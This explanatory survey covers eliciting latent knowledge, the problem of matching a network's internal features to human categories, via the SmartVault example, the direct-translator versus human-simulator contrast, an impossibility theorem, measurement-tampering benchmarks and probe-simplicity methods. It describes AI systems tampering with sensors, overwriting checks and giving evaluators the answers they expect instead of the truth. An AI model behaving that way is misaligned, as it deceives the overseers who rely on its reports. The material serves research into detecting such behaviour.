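# Objectives for matching a neural network's internal features to human categories

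## What does it mean to match a network's features to human categories?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or video, into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. Some patterns in the activations track properties of the input. A property represented in this way is called a feature, and the network often represents it as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each activation. People sort situations into categories such as "striped", "diamond" or "tampering", but training does not require a network's features to correspond to these categories. Matching the two means finding a function, called a reporter, from activations to answers in human categories. A probe is a small reporter that reads a single category, often through a weighted sum of activations.

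Researchers routinely match a network's features to categories that people can see in the data. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, reviewed methods that link internal representations to concepts people understand, and found that most of the nine papers they selected used concept activation vectors or a variant. To find such a vector for stripes, a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes and looks for the direction in activation space that separates the two sets. The researcher then treats that direction as the network's version of "striped", which anyone can check against more pictures.

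Matching is harder when a fact shapes the network's computation but people cannot see it. Many reporters may agree with every answer people can check and still disagree about the rest. To choose among them, training needs an objective, a score to minimise, that is lowest for the right reporter. Nobody has yet shown an objective that does this for every network.

### The SmartVault

The standard example of the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The building has a camera, many other sensors, and actuators. No human could operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI system does. Its core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and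 forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault takes those actions. A search procedure tries many sequences, a second model trained on human judgments rates the forecast footage, and the system carries out the sequence with the best rating.

The ratings reward plans whose predicted footage looks good, and a plan might achieve this by swapping the diamond for a fake or feeding the camera a false picture. Extra cameras help only until some plan fools all of them. But the predictor could hardly forecast the footage correctly once the camera stopped showing the room unless its activations carried information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, that uses the same activations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. With a trustworthy reporter, the human overseers could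 reject a plan that involves tampering without understanding how the tampering works.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes the predictor as "knowing" about the theft. It doesn't define the word formally, but lists symptoms of knowing. One is that some feature of the computation correlates robustly with the fact in question, and that this correlation is part of the reason the predictor does well. Another is that the same output would have scored much worse if the fact had been different.

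### What the two reporters compute

To make "the right answer" precise enough to argue about, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. It gives the probability of each value of a node given the values of the nodes that point to it. A node can represent something as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on one wire. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes the joint probability of all the others, and uses the result to predict the second part of the video. The human has a different net. After seeing both parts of the video and the list of actions, the human infers the likely values of the remaining nodes in that net and answers from the nodes the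 question concerns.

The first candidate, the direct translator, starts from the predictor's nodes. Say the human net has one node for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor's net has a node for every position (x, y, z) that records what is at that point. The direct translator loops over the positions, finds the diamond, and sets the human node to the value that covers that position. It fills in the other human nodes it needs with similar functions, then answers as a person with those nodes would.

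The human simulator takes from the predictor only what a person would see: the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part. It then runs the human's own inference on them, so the human nodes represent what a person would believe after watching the video.

Some notation helps show where the two must differ. Let z be the predictor's internal state and o(z) be everything in z that a person would see. The function t translates the predictor's nodes into the human nodes, h is the human's inference of those nodes from observations, and g is the last step, from the human nodes to an answer.

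- Direct translator: answer = g(t(z))
- Human simulator: answer = g(h(o(z)))

If two states z₁ and z₂ give a person the same things to see, so that o(z₁) = o(z₂), the human simulator has to return the same answer for both, however much the states differ elsewhere. The direct translator is under no such constraint. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of a contest the group held in 2022, sets out a pair of this kind, with the question whether the diamond is still on the pedestal:

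| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond and hacked the camera | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | No |

When a situation is simple enough for a person to judge correctly, h(o(z)) and t(z) are the same, so the two reporters give the same answer. Correct labels from these situations therefore do not distinguish one reporter from the other.

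Christiano and colleagues also give an example precise enough to write as code. The world is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, and the predictor assigns probabilities to whole histories of the grid. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain these counts with a short catalogue of objects. One object, D, has size 5 and moves diagonally. To find the probability that a D is at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all cell histories that contain the matching pattern there. The human simulator converts each history into counts, infers which objects a person would posit to explain them, and returns the probability of a D under that inference. The direct translator is clearly the correct mapping here, because a D is a certain pattern of cells.

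Outside such constructed worlds, the paper acknowledges that it cannot say in general what the translation t should be, or why it should exist. The intuition is that both nets predict well because each corresponds in some way to reality, so the correct t would map the predictor's nodes to reality and then to the human nodes. This seems reasonable, but no training procedure can compute such a t, because nobody has specified the step through reality. The paper therefore relies on clear cases and sets ambiguous ones aside. A thief who takes the diamond and leaves a fake has clearly removed it, but if someone replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years, whether it has been removed depends on what "diamond" means.

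The two terms are still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies them to language models trained to optimise their outputs for what an evaluator can currently observe.

### When the units do not line up

An ontology mismatch occurs when a network and people divide the world into different units. The net with a node for every position is already an example. A short loop can translate between it and the human net, but other mismatches can require a much longer translation. Christiano and colleagues first consider a predictor that models only atoms, while people think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids. They find this example useful but rather unlikely, and they expect such a tidy mismatch to be among the easier ones to resolve.

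A network's features can also be at a higher level than human categories. A predictor might forecast events from regularities in whole societies, with no variable for what any individual believes or wants. Someone could in principle derive facts about individuals from those regularities, but training a reporter to answer questions about individuals may more easily produce one that imitates what a human would say.

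The paper's greatest concern is a messy predictor, whose internal units are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and perhaps not recognisable as abstractions at all. Rules about how to reason might be mixed with beliefs about particular objects. The predictor might also work directly from a web of correlations that captures something real but has no hierarchy. The paper pointed to the language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some structures but could not interpret many others. It claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule out future networks like this.

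Christiano and colleagues give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute much of the credit for earlier work on this problem, which its researchers discussed as "ontology identification". The earliest write-up they know of is Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which examines what should happen to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its model of the world. Suppose its designers define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms, and the agent's model later replaces atoms with quantum fields as its basic units. The definition then refers to nothing in the model. De Blanc proposed pairing states of the old and new models that behave alike. Christiano and colleagues think this fails for much the same reasons as the objectives they examine.

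In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) asks what corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model of the world, the quantities that the model infers but never observes directly. People care about some of these quantities, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. A match would be some function of variables in the world, or in someone else's model of it. Some latent variables have no match, since a person can care about the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist. Trees are more likely to have one, because the pattern recurs all over the planet and one tree carries information about the next, which makes the category useful even in a very alien model of the world. On this view, whether a match exists has to be established separately for each category.

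A later theorem gives conditions under which a match must exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observable variables X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. Alice can then guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. Their standard example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature can be determined from any large chunk, and the detailed states of two distant chunks are independent given the temperature. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially mediates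 between X₁ and X₂, so Alice's must be computable from X₁. The same argument applies to X₂. Versions of the result also hold when the conditions are only approximately satisfied.

If the human is Alice, the predictor is Bob, and the two observables are the early and late footage from the vault, then redundancy fails over those observables, because after a perfect swap the late footage no longer determines whether the real diamond is present. A translation may still exist, but the theorem does not guarantee one. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that some function from the predictor's variables to the human category exists, not how to make training find that function.

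Wentworth and Lorell are nonetheless fairly optimistic about ordinary cases. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the candidate meanings before they hear it. Researchers have found a good deal of human-interpretable structure in current networks, and can graft or merge separately trained networks with some success, which suggests that these networks learn similar representations. This evidence is about what usually happens, and most of the dispute over objectives is about whether that is enough.

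### Proposing an objective and trying to break it

Most of the objectives that Christiano and colleagues consider have the same form:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

The answer loss measures how badly the reporter answers questions that people can judge, and it is zero for a good answer. The penalty, which machine-learning researchers call a regularizer, measures some other property of the reporter, such as its size or running time. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts, and the paper's pseudocode uses 0.1. When the labels contain no errors, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same answer loss, so their totals differ only by λ times the difference between their penalties. The one with the smaller penalty then has the lower total for any positive λ. For the objective to favor the direct translator, its penalty must be the smaller one, whatever predictor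 training produces. When some labels are mistaken, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a lower answer loss, which the penalty must then offset.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests each proposal in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes an objective, and the breaker describes a possible predictor and a possible human model for which it might fail. The builder says what the desired reporter would do in that case, and the breaker names a bad reporter that the objective would prefer or fail to exclude. The builder can reply that the scenario is incoherent or that training would find the good reporter anyway. If the reply fails, the case is a counterexample and the builder needs a new objective. In the opening round, the builder suggests training on questions that people can answer with confidence. The breaker gives the predictor and the human different Bayes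 nets and names the human simulator as the bad reporter, which defeats the proposal.

In a valid counterexample, the reporter's answer must be unambiguously wrong about something concrete that a person would easily understand. We must also have good reason to think that the model has the relevant language and information, for instance because it correctly predicts the consequences of a theft while the reporter answers that no theft occurred. The builder, in turn, must ensure that training the predictor and reporter together takes only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, and that the finished system runs about as fast, since developers might otherwise skip the safer version.

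Christiano and colleagues use a worst-case standard, under which an objective must work however the predictor represents the world, so even an unlikely counterexample counts. They worry that a method that depends on people being able to outsmart the system may stop working soon after the system overtakes them, perhaps with little warning and no time to invent a replacement. They also say that they can try out many objectives on paper in the time it would take to implement one, including on cases that the networks of the day were too weak to exhibit. They answer the objection that no real network is a tidy Bayes net by saying that it would be odd for a method to handle messy networks and fail on a tidy one.

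The worst-case standard can rule out a method that would have worked on every network anyone ever trains. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges this. It considers it plausible that a mixture of its own defeated proposals would handle straightforward ontology mismatch in practice, though it expects the mixture to fail for large models that carry out optimisation of their own. It also leaves open whether the worst-case problem has a solution; Christiano put the chance at perhaps 50 per cent.

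Most interpretability research, the study of how networks compute their outputs, takes the opposite approach. Researchers study how existing models represent things and hope to extend what they learn as models grow. The methods that Holmberg and colleagues reviewed are of this kind. Christiano and colleagues consider the two approaches closely related, because an interpretability researcher who has several readings of the same activations also needs a rule for deciding which is correct. If a single activation encodes the category, almost any sensible rule will work. If the category is a very complicated function of the activations, the result depends on the rule, because the reporter is flexible enough to produce the structure the researcher hopes to find even when the network doesn't contain it. The same objective can therefore succeed on the existing models tested and still fail under the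 worst-case standard, which concerns what could happen.

Many current objectives come from a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held in January and February 2022. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Winning proposals had survived the counterexamples ARC had listed so far, but ARC published a further counterexample to each family of winners that it described. Entrants converged on the same ideas more often than ARC had expected, and a handful of families covered about 90 per cent of the submissions. These families included penalties on how much of the predictor a reporter reads, rewards for answers that a second AI finds useful, and tests that use the reporter to alter the predictor's state and observe the effects.

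## Why are correct labels not enough?

The simplest objective is the answer loss with no added penalty. People label the situations they understand, and the reporter is trained on those labels in the hope that it will also answer correctly where nobody can check. To collect the labels, Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI run the SmartVault. It may try to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone watching can tell. This plan could work because the predictor already represents what is happening in the vault, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer questions might be to translate that representation into human terms.

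However, training on these labels doesn't favor this translation, because the human simulator matches them equally well. Adding more labels of the same kind doesn't change this.

Suppose one thief in the data fooled the labeller, who wrote "safe" when the pedestal was empty. The direct translator answers "gone" and incurs a loss on that example, while the human simulator answers "safe" and incurs none. They tie on every other example, so this one mistake makes the human simulator the better fit. This happens only if the mistake follows from what the labeller saw. If the labeller recognised the theft but pressed the wrong key, both reporters get the example wrong.

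### How many mistakes are too many?

Even one mistake of this kind is too many unless something else, such as a penalty, favours the direct translator. With such a penalty, training can tolerate some errors, and Christiano and colleagues expect the tolerable error rate to depend on how much data the reporter needs. A rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be enough for 10,000 examples, while a billion examples would require a rate of around one in a billion. They don't consider even that rate extraordinary, provided that people label only what they are sure of and something alerts them to ways they might be wrong.

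They suggest several ways to reach such rates. A person could compare the reporter's answer with an alternative, and the loss would penalise the answer only if it was unambiguously worse. An AI critic could point out how a judgement might be mistaken, and a person who then becomes unsure would give no label. Developers could also look for the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers where the two reporters disagree, and recheck or discard them. Learning from fewer examples would help too, but some ways of doing this, such as letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor, might favour the human simulator.

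Christiano and colleagues therefore treat labelling errors as the easier half of the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose objection they discuss, is less optimistic about powerful systems, because he thinks the best explanation of the labels will always include the person who gave them. Current networks do not copy every error. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites earlier experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's mistakes. Mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as rewarding agreement with the user, are harder to remove.

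### Three ways of getting better labels

The two reporters would have different losses if the training data included situations that fool an observer, labeled by someone who knows what really happened. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to obtain such labels. Each rules out the human simulator described so far, but not a more sophisticated one.

A trusted operator runs the SmartVault, tries to fool a colleague who sees only the video and the actions, and then labels the example. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of a few and builds a plan around one of them. The observer thinks of a few others, finds no sign of them, and wrongly concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

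But the observer could have understood the operator's plan if someone had explained it. A reporter could therefore do the best inference it can in the human Bayes net, in effect imitating an observer who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would detect the use of flaw 9. It would miss the operator's trick only when the predictor also missed it, and then the direct translator would answer wrongly too, so no training example distinguishes the two reporters. They would give different answers later, when the SmartVault finds an attack that depends on something missing from the human Bayes net, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

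People could improve their model of the world by reading, experimenting and considering new hypotheses, and AI assistants could speed this up. Christiano and colleagues assume the assistants are honest and capable. Proposals such as debate and iterated amplification aim for this by splitting a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to judge. An operator with this better understanding could then devise and label attacks that no inference in the original human net would reveal.

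The counterexample depends on the builder having limited resources. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to lower its loss, may give the network some knowledge using far fewer resources than people would need to gain it through science. Christiano and colleagues compare training a stronger version of AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, with training a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The explaining system could easily require far more resources. With limited resources, the builder may therefore be unable to bring human understanding up to the predictor's level. A reporter that reasons as well as possible within the best human understanding those resources allow would match every label but still miss an attack that relies on something people hadn't learned. This particular counterexample would not apply to a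 developer willing to use unlimited resources.

**Imitative generalization would have people adopt the best predictive model that training can find.** This speculative method searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people predict best. A learned function estimates what a person, helped by AI, would predict after adopting a given change, and the search keeps the change that gives the most accurate predictions. If the search works as well as gradient descent does on the predictor, people end up with a model about as good as the predictor's and can use it to label examples.

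The best model might contain no node for "diamond" or "robber". Someone who used it could predict the footage very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code that simulates our universe, along with a renderer that lets us watch ourselves in it. People might match the code to everyday objects in a few years, even if discovering the code themselves would have taken tens of thousands. The right match might even be obvious once someone found it. But a training procedure needs a statement of what makes a match right for any model, and people hoped to avoid writing that statement by using labels.

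### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe training with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with added nodes for an AI system's decisions and the score those decisions earn. Their main example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects the reported quantities, so the system may be able to infer it. The developers cannot directly check the system's answers about sunshine.

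The theorem relies on these definitions:

- **Honest.** An answer y about a variable Y is honest if no other value is more probable according to the system's own model of the world: Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every y′.
- **Robustly capable.** A system is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected score on each of them. A new distribution might be weather reports from a hotter country, or reports from a station whose wind gauge has jammed.
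- **Evaluation simulator.** This system gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider most likely. It is the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be a person.

An honest answer can be false. For example, a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes may honestly overrule a correct call. Rewarding true answers still rewards honesty, because a system earns the most points on average by giving its best guess, but developers can reward only what an evaluator believes is true.

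Friedl and colleagues first consider an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the system's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. Suppose the system puts the chance of a theft at 90 per cent and the chance that the evaluator will say "theft" at 20 per cent. It scores better by answering "no theft". If the evaluator instead errs at random one time in ten, "theft" is still the better answer. When mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. This result holds under some technical conditions, including that the answer affects nothing in the environment except the score.

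The main theorem assumes an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but makes some on at least one other distribution. If the training strategy selects only for robust capability on the training distributions, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

The proof compares two scoring rules. One gives a point for the most probable value of Y given the observations, and the other gives a point for agreeing with the evaluator. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same behaviour is optimal under both rules, and a system that always maximises agreement gets a perfect training score. On the distribution where the evaluator errs, that system gives the evaluator's answer, unlike an honest system. An indifferent strategy does not exclude the system that maximises agreement.

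Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers only strategies that are indifferent between two systems, meaning that, for all the developers know, the strategy may output either one. Their abstract describes the result more broadly, as covering every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour. But a strategy could score only behaviour and still be more likely to produce honest systems because of the network's architecture or the way gradient descent searches. The theorem also doesn't give the probability that the evaluation simulator will emerge. It shows only that the developers cannot rule it out.

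The theorem's other main assumptions make the result more worrying. It assumes perfect feedback in training, so better labelling of the same situations would not help. It also assumes that the developers and the system agree on which variables exist, and that each question refers to exactly one of them. This rules out ontology mismatch, so correct labels are not enough even when every human category has an exact counterpart in the system's model. With a mismatch, it isn't clear what an honest answer about a missing category would be.

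Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might use interpretability methods to provide feedback, though they don't offer a solution. An objective that depends on activations or a penalty on the reporter's structure can distinguish two systems that behave identically in training, and the theorem doesn't rule out either approach.

### Training on what people can check

The theorem permits the bad outcome without predicting it, so researchers have to find out by experiment how training actually generalises.

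*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents an early test of this. Each example in its four text datasets has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In the trusted part of the data, the measurements always match the truth, so they serve as correct labels. The untrusted part includes fake positives, where every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur. The task is to distinguish these from real positives without any true labels from the untrusted part. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random real positive is rated higher than a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

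One dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a Diamond object. A protector and a robber each run code, and three measurements check the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber has removed the diamond, but a hard rock passes the hardness check and the protector's code has overwritten the functions behind the other two checks.

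As a baseline, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the trusted examples alone, which amounts to using the plain answer loss. Their other techniques also use the untrusted examples and start from a model that has learned to predict the measurements, including tampered ones. One trains a probe to recognise examples where the measurements disagree, since disagreement may indicate a failed attempt at tampering. Another trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look stranger than real ones. A third, probing after concept erasure, removes the direction in activation space that separates all-positive examples from the rest, then uses what remains to train a probe on the trusted labels.

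| Dataset | Question | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the vault? | 25,000 in each of 8 variants | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story really reach its profit target? | 3,825 | Three probing techniques beat the baselines |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a stated condition? | 5,313 | Two probing techniques beat the baselines |
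| Function correctness | Is a program correct, beyond passing its tests? | 113,560 | No technique beat the baselines |

The stories are the clearest example of how correct labels can mislead. Probes trained on the trusted stories scored clearly below 0.5 on the harder ones, so they tended to rate fake positives above real ones even though the trusted labels were correct. A probe trained with true labels for the harder stories was nearly perfect, so the information was present in the activations.

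The paper is inconsistent about how much room for improvement remains on the diamond programs. One passage says that no technique comes close to a probe trained on true labels, but the summary says that four do. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and the experiments included no attempts to evade detection. Roger and colleagues had hoped that tampering would be easier to detect than other hidden facts, because failed attempts leave evidence. The text-properties and function-correctness datasets contain no such evidence, and the researchers could not tell whether its absence or the techniques themselves caused the poor results.

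Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether a distracting feature can draw a method away from the truth. In one experiment, they trained a linear probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. For each problem, they gave one randomly chosen solution an irrelevant feature, such as extra punctuation or a character in the prompt who agreed with it. They also tested methods that use no labels on the same problems. Performance fell when the added feature was salient, meaning that it stood out strongly in the model's activations.

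The agreeing character matters most when choosing between reporters, because "someone believes this" is close to what a human simulator reports. Statements comparing two numbers include no such character, so a probe trained on their labels cannot learn to ignore one.

Canavan and colleagues also used statements from a fact-checking website, each labelled for accuracy and, separately, for political leaning, which was unrelated to accuracy. Most methods picked up the political leaning even when prompted for accuracy. The researchers also tested a mix of mathematics and political value judgements, where a good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the value judgements. No technique was reliably good across all the tests, and combining labelled easy examples with unsupervised methods only partly helped. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which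 answered without written reasoning, so the results may not carry over to much stronger systems.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* keeps the faulty feedback but describes the evaluator, including its faults, in each training prompt. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the data, in the hope that the model will extrapolate.

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on politically slanted articles, with each prompt describing the article's slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked the model for unbiased writing on 1,350 new pairs of prompts. An AI grader judged 64.8 per cent of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent after training without descriptions and 49.4 per cent after training with shuffled descriptions. The original model scored 82.0 per cent with the same instruction,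 so the descriptions prevented a little under half of the decline caused by the slanted data. The grader came from the same model family as the system that wrote the training articles, and the researchers treat the numbers as only indicative.

In the second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, and the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. Training used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test prompt described an evaluator with s = 0. The model endorsed wrong answers 21.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 per cent after training without descriptions. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to follow the description, but in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as the original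 model.

Whenever s was below 1, the training reward already favoured the true answer, so the model had to extrapolate a pattern beyond the data. In the SmartVault, no training example would reward reporting a theft that every available evaluator misses. Describing an ideal evaluator there could lead the model to report either what is true or what an exceptionally careful person would conclude from the footage. One-digit addition cannot distinguish these outcomes, because a careful person gets the sums right.

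## Does choosing the simplest mapping work?

The direct translator and the human simulator fit correct labels equally well, so training needs another criterion for choosing between them. Developers could penalise complicated reporters and hope that the simplest one that fits the labels is the direct translator.

The argument for this is that the human simulator has more to store, because it must contain a human's whole model of the world: the categories, how they affect one another, and a procedure for inferring them from footage. It must also extract the footage from the predictor's activations. The direct translator needs only a definition of each category in terms of those activations. It can leave out how thieves affect diamonds, because the predictor has already computed those effects.

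Christiano and colleagues write the penalty as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, has much the same effect. Early stopping, which ends training before the parameters have moved far from their starting values, is another option. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the sum of squares is the most realistic measure of complexity, but they don't try to improve on it because they think essentially every measure fails for the same reason.

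The translator's advantage over the simulator should grow when the reporter answers a narrower range of questions. Developers could train a separate reporter for questions about where diamonds are, or even for one exact question. A translator for that question defines only a few categories, but a simulator still needs most of the human model, because a person's beliefs about the diamond depend on their beliefs about doors, cameras and thieves. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would help, because developers could train a general reporter and require it to agree with the narrow one.

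### When the predictor is very large

The simulator's length depends only on the human model. The translator's length also depends on the predictor and has no obvious limit. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room. If the predictor works with rigid bodies, the definition of a person may be manageable. If it works with molecules, the reporter first has to define rigid bodies in terms of molecules, and a predictor that works with atoms or fields requires further layers of definition. Eventually the definition of "person" becomes longer than a complete model of how people judge what they see, and the penalty selects the simulator. Asking only one question doesn't prevent this, because the definition of a single category can be too long.

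They concede that this example is unrealistic and that the number of layers must be finite, since the physical world has only finite complexity. But other kinds of ontology mismatch could also make translation long, and they thought it plausible that translation was already quite complex for the networks of 2021.

A preference for simplicity may also penalize the simulator less than expected. A predictor that forecasts footage of people needs some model of how people behave, and a reporter trained alongside it could reuse that model instead of storing its own. Christiano and colleagues consider this almost inevitable in joint training. They still focus on a simulator with its own model of people, because it can already be simpler than the translator, and preventing reuse would not eliminate it.

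### Counting the costs in the Game of Life

In their Game of Life world, the predictor tracks individual cells and people see only the number of live cells in each block. The predictor needs very few rules. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. To make a forecast, the predictor discards the grid histories that disagree with the counts so far and rescales the probabilities of the rest. People do the same with histories of objects, using this catalogue:

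| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays to it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays to it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers between sizes | Active decays to it on 1% of steps |
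| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along rows or columns at speed 2 | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

A penalty on description length selects the shorter reporter. The direct translator needs a lookup from each object's name to its pattern of cells. The human simulator needs the catalogue, which gives the probability of each history of objects. Christiano and colleagues assume that everything else in the two reporters is short. If D has five cells, the lookup is tiny and the penalty selects the translator. If D is a moving pattern of a million cells, the lookup has to store all of them, while the catalogue entry only changes from "5" to "1,000,000". In general, the lookup grows in proportion to the number of cells and the catalogue grows more slowly, so the simulator is shorter for large enough objects.

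This assumes that the pattern has no shorter description. If a large D consisted of one small part repeated many times, the translator could store the part and a rule for repeating it.

**Computation.** Suppose the question is how likely a D is at a certain place and time. The translator compares its stored pattern with each history of the grid, cell by cell, so its work also grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The simulator must find which histories of objects agree with the counts. Christiano and colleagues assume that when the objects are larger, people also observe the world in larger blocks. The work of checking the counts then grows more slowly than the number of cells, so the simulator again needs less computation than the translator when the objects are large enough. If people kept the same small blocks, the simulator would have many more counts to check for each object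 and would lose some or all of this advantage.

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, the reporter that translates takes n units for a pattern of n cells, and the reporter that simulates takes 1,000√n units. The two are equal when n = 1,000√n, which gives √n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000. Translation therefore takes fewer units than simulation for patterns of under a million cells, and more for larger patterns.

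| Cells in the pattern | Cost of translation | Cost of simulation | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Direct translator |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Neither |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | Human simulator |

Making the human model ten times as complex only moves the crossover point to 100 million cells. The same simplicity penalty could therefore work on every network researchers have tested and fail on a larger one.

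### Would the simulator grow as well?

The calculation treats the human model as fixed, which may understate how well the penalty works. If AI assistants help people label the data, the simulator has to imitate a person who has learned whatever the assistants could teach. A developer who can train a larger predictor can also train more capable assistants, so the simulator would grow along with the translator.

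Giving the person AI assistants might not lengthen the human simulator's description enough to make the translator the simpler mapping. The description that the best human science requires may have an upper limit, however much computing power goes into it, and the translator for a large predictor could exceed that limit. The assistants may also share most of their parameters with the predictor, since training a separate set would be expensive. A reporter that can reuse those parameters needs few of its own to imitate an assisted person. Using assistants probably works better when simplicity is measured by computing time, because developers may be able to keep finding harder inference problems for the simulator to solve. When it is measured by description length, using assistants makes the counterexample less certain but doesn't remove it.

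### Measuring the simplicity of a probe

Researchers who study language have had to measure simplicity for a different reason. When they train a probe to read a grammatical property from a language model's activations and the probe succeeds, they want to know whether the model represents the property or the probe learned the task by itself.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used random labels to separate these possibilities. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of activations. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn the control task only by recognising each word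 and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe beats the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 20 points at memorising meaningless labels. Judged by accuracy alone, it looks slightly better, although its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

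Hewitt and Liang also tried several ways to simplify probes. Smaller hidden layers and weight decay of the right strength helped, and so did using fewer training examples for parts of speech. Early stopping and dropout didn't help. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular method at the time. So a technique that developers think of as a complexity penalty may do little to limit what a reporter can memorise.

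Instead of comparing two accuracies, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits a probe, then uses its predictions to encode the labels:

description length = bits for the probe − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

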